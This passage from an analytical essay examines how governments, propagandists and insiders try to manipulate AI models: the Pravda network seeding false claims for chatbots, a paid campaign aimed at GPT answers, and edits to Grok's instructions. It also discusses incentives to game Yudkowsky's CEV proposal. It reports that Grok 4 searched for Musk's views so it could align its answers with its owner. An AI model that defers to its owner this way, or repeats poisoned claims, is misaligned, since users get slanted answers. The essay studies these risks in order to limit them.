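The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites had few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had suggested that the real audience might be the software that collects text for AI systems. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

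A later study found a much smaller effect than NewsGuard had. In August 2025 Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated Kremlin-linked false claims in 5% of 416 answers and cited the network's sites in 8%. The chatbots cited those sites mostly on obscure questions where better sources were scarce. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was already promoting, which probably explains much of the difference. Both results fit the earlier experiments on corrupted training data, in which a few documents had a large effect when little else covered the subject.

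In the second case, an American firm, Clock Tower X, disclosed under US foreign-agent law in September 2025 that it was working for the Israeli government under a $6 million contract. Most of the work was ordinary online publicity, but the filing also listed websites and content intended to affect how GPT models frame their answers. Nobody has published evidence that this worked, but the contract shows that a government will pay millions of dollars for a campaign that includes trying to influence chatbots. At $10 an identity, the same money would buy 600,000 contributors, several hundred times as many as took part in either of the two public consultations on model behaviour.

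Governments can also put pressure on developers openly. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 told US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into them. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the order removes a bias or imposes one. The order isn't manipulation as defined here, because a customer may state what it wants to buy. But a government that can change a product's values through a purchasing rule doesn't need to invent contributors to do it.

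In February 2026 the US defence department went further and demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was more about contract terms than the model's values, but the government was again putting pressure on the company that sets the rules.

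### Sharing control to remove the motive

Caps, fees and fines make manipulation less rewarding or more expensive. Another approach is to give people so much of what they want that they have little to gain from fighting for more. Suppose full control of an AI would be worth $1 billion to someone, and a shared arrangement would give them $990 million of that. They would then gain only $10 million by taking control.

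In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed an arrangement of this kind for a future superintelligence. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, then act where those improved wishes agree. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, people couldn't misreport what they want on a ballot, because the AI would study the people themselves. Baum accepts that this may avoid attempts to change people's current values, but expects other forms of manipulation to take their place.

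One stated aim of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He asks what advice al-Qaeda programmers would give to an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence, if they were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept would be to consult what everyone would want if they were wiser, and by the same reasoning the al-Qaeda programmers should follow that advice themselves. Both sides can agree to this because each expects that wiser people would come to share its view.

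Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other write a number into an AI, and both would be unhappy with a number in between. They could still agree to let the AI find the answer by sound scientific reasoning. Agreement is easier before anyone knows the answer, and the same is true of CEV. If one side learned that wiser people would reject its religion, it would have a very strong motive to stop the project.

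Yudkowsky left open whether the idea removes the motive even among careful people. He asked whether projects would have anything to fight over if we set aside every one that simply wants to take over the world, and answered, "I honestly don't know." He also conceded that the programmers' choice of method might greatly affect the outcome. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the proposal recommends ignoring the politics of AI design. That objection seems right for the next few years, because the people most likely to fight are the ones Yudkowsky sets aside.

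### Who gets a share

CEV gives everyone a share, but somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats the proposal sympathetically in *Superintelligence* (2014), concedes that people may still have motives to fight for including fewer people. If shares are equal and the thing people want is in limited supply, cutting the group from 8 billion people to 1 million makes each remaining share 8,000 times as large.

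How much that matters depends on what people want. Someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life might get it from one share in 8 billion, if a superintelligence makes the world rich enough. Someone who cares how everyone else lives, or what happens to distant galaxies, could always do more with a larger share.

People have already proposed narrower groups for reasons other than greed. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests starting from a select group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, and presents this as a politically neutral choice. Many people who never had a chance of winning a Nobel Prize would disagree, and a government that expected the world to adopt the rule would have a reason to influence how the committees choose.

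Arbital defends counting everyone now alive partly on moral grounds and partly because it is an obvious place for people to agree. One stated reason for leaving out animals and the dead is that they can't protest or withdraw their support. Living people can, which is a reason to include them. But as a comment on the page objects, the same reasoning gives those who can cause the most trouble a claim to more than an equal share. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break away.

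The Arbital account itself gives extra influence to the people who build or fund the AI. These contributors might fear that most of humanity, even when wiser, would endorse something terrible, such as keeping artificial people as slaves. The account therefore suggests letting the contributors' own extrapolated wishes, weighted by each person's contribution to the project, approve or reject the result but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the wishes of anyone who would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This may be a sensible precaution, but it makes being a contributor valuable again, so people have a reason to compete over who counts as one.

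### When threats pay

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, found a more serious problem in one version of CEV. In that version, representatives of everyone's extrapolated wishes negotiate over what the AI should do. If they don't agree, one randomly chosen person gets their way. This random dictatorship, discussed earlier, limits each person's influence very well, but here it serves as a threat in the negotiation.

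Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else suffer. For the other 99%, a good future is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and the future the 1% want is worth −100. Without an agreement, the expected value for the majority is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would let the 1% have all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. If the bad future were worth −50 instead, the value without an agreement would be 0.49, and the 1% could still demand about half of what the majority would otherwise have.

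The more harm people want to do, the more this procedure gives them. A movement that expected the AI to use it would therefore have a reason to raise its children to hate outsiders sincerely. Pretending to hate them shouldn't work, because the AI is supposed to see what people really want.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and agreed that negotiations should not start from a random dictatorship. Cederborg suggests that an AI should ignore wishes about a particular person unless they express concern for that person's welfare or the person would approve of them. This would remove the threat in the example, but somebody would have to define which wishes are about whom, and people could also fight over the rule itself.

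None of this can protect a present-day assistant, because nobody knows how to calculate what people would want if they were wiser. The Arbital account calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) much too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI.

### Controlling the people who set the limits

Every method discussed so far leaves someone in charge of the rules, and limits on contributors make that position more valuable. In an earlier example, the developer set a default of 50 and moved the setting only part of the way from there to the average. Suppose an actor with a stake of $1 billion could choose the default instead. If the setting moves all the way to the average, choosing the default is worth nothing to them. If it moves half the way, the choice is worth up to $500 million, and if it moves a tenth of the way, up to $900 million.

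The break-even condition also applies to insiders. A contributor might cost $10 and move the AI by a thousandth of a per cent of the scale, while an engineer who can edit the assistant's instructions might cost $1 million to bribe and move it across the whole scale. At a stake of $100 million, bribing the engineer is worthwhile unless the risk of exposure is very high. Baum notes that outsiders could hack the system or influence its designers, and that the designers could use the public's participation to make a biased design look legitimate, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections.

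An insider can change what an AI says with a single edit to its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change bypassed its review process and broke its internal policies, but did not say who had made it.

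The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. These are sensible measures against a rogue employee. The instructions are a few pages of text. A single edit affected answers to large numbers of people within hours, whereas the attacker in the invented-animal experiment had to supply a tenth of the feedback.

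Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said an update had activated old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about causing offence, which led it to echo extremist users. There was no sign of an attack this time, but xAI's own update had removed the limits on what a few users could do.

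Review procedures also don't prevent changes that the owner wants. In July 2025 Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer, *The New York Times* reported that September. The newspaper also reported that updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions it tested. Musk was entitled to make these changes, and he has said that earlier versions leaned to the left. But an authorised change to the chatbot's politics can affect users in the same way as an unauthorised one.

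An AI may defer to its owner's views without being told to. When Grok 4 came out that month, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when users asked the model what it thought, it had reasoned that it should look for the views of xAI or Musk and align itself with the company. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

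A developer can limit insiders in some of the same ways it limits contributors. It could require several people to approve each change, so that an actor has to bribe all of them. If each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of reporting a bribe, the chance that none does is about 33%, compared with 80% for one reviewer. But this assumes that the reviewers act independently, which may not be true if they all owe their jobs to the same owner.

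In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considers a stricter limit. A "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome of CEV and answer only yes or no, and the programmers couldn't adjust it. According to Arbital, programmers who check the result may catch a disastrous error, but may also be tempted to replace anything they dislike. A judge who can only say yes or no can't steer the AI towards a result of their own. But someone who prefers the status quo could still pay the judge to say no.
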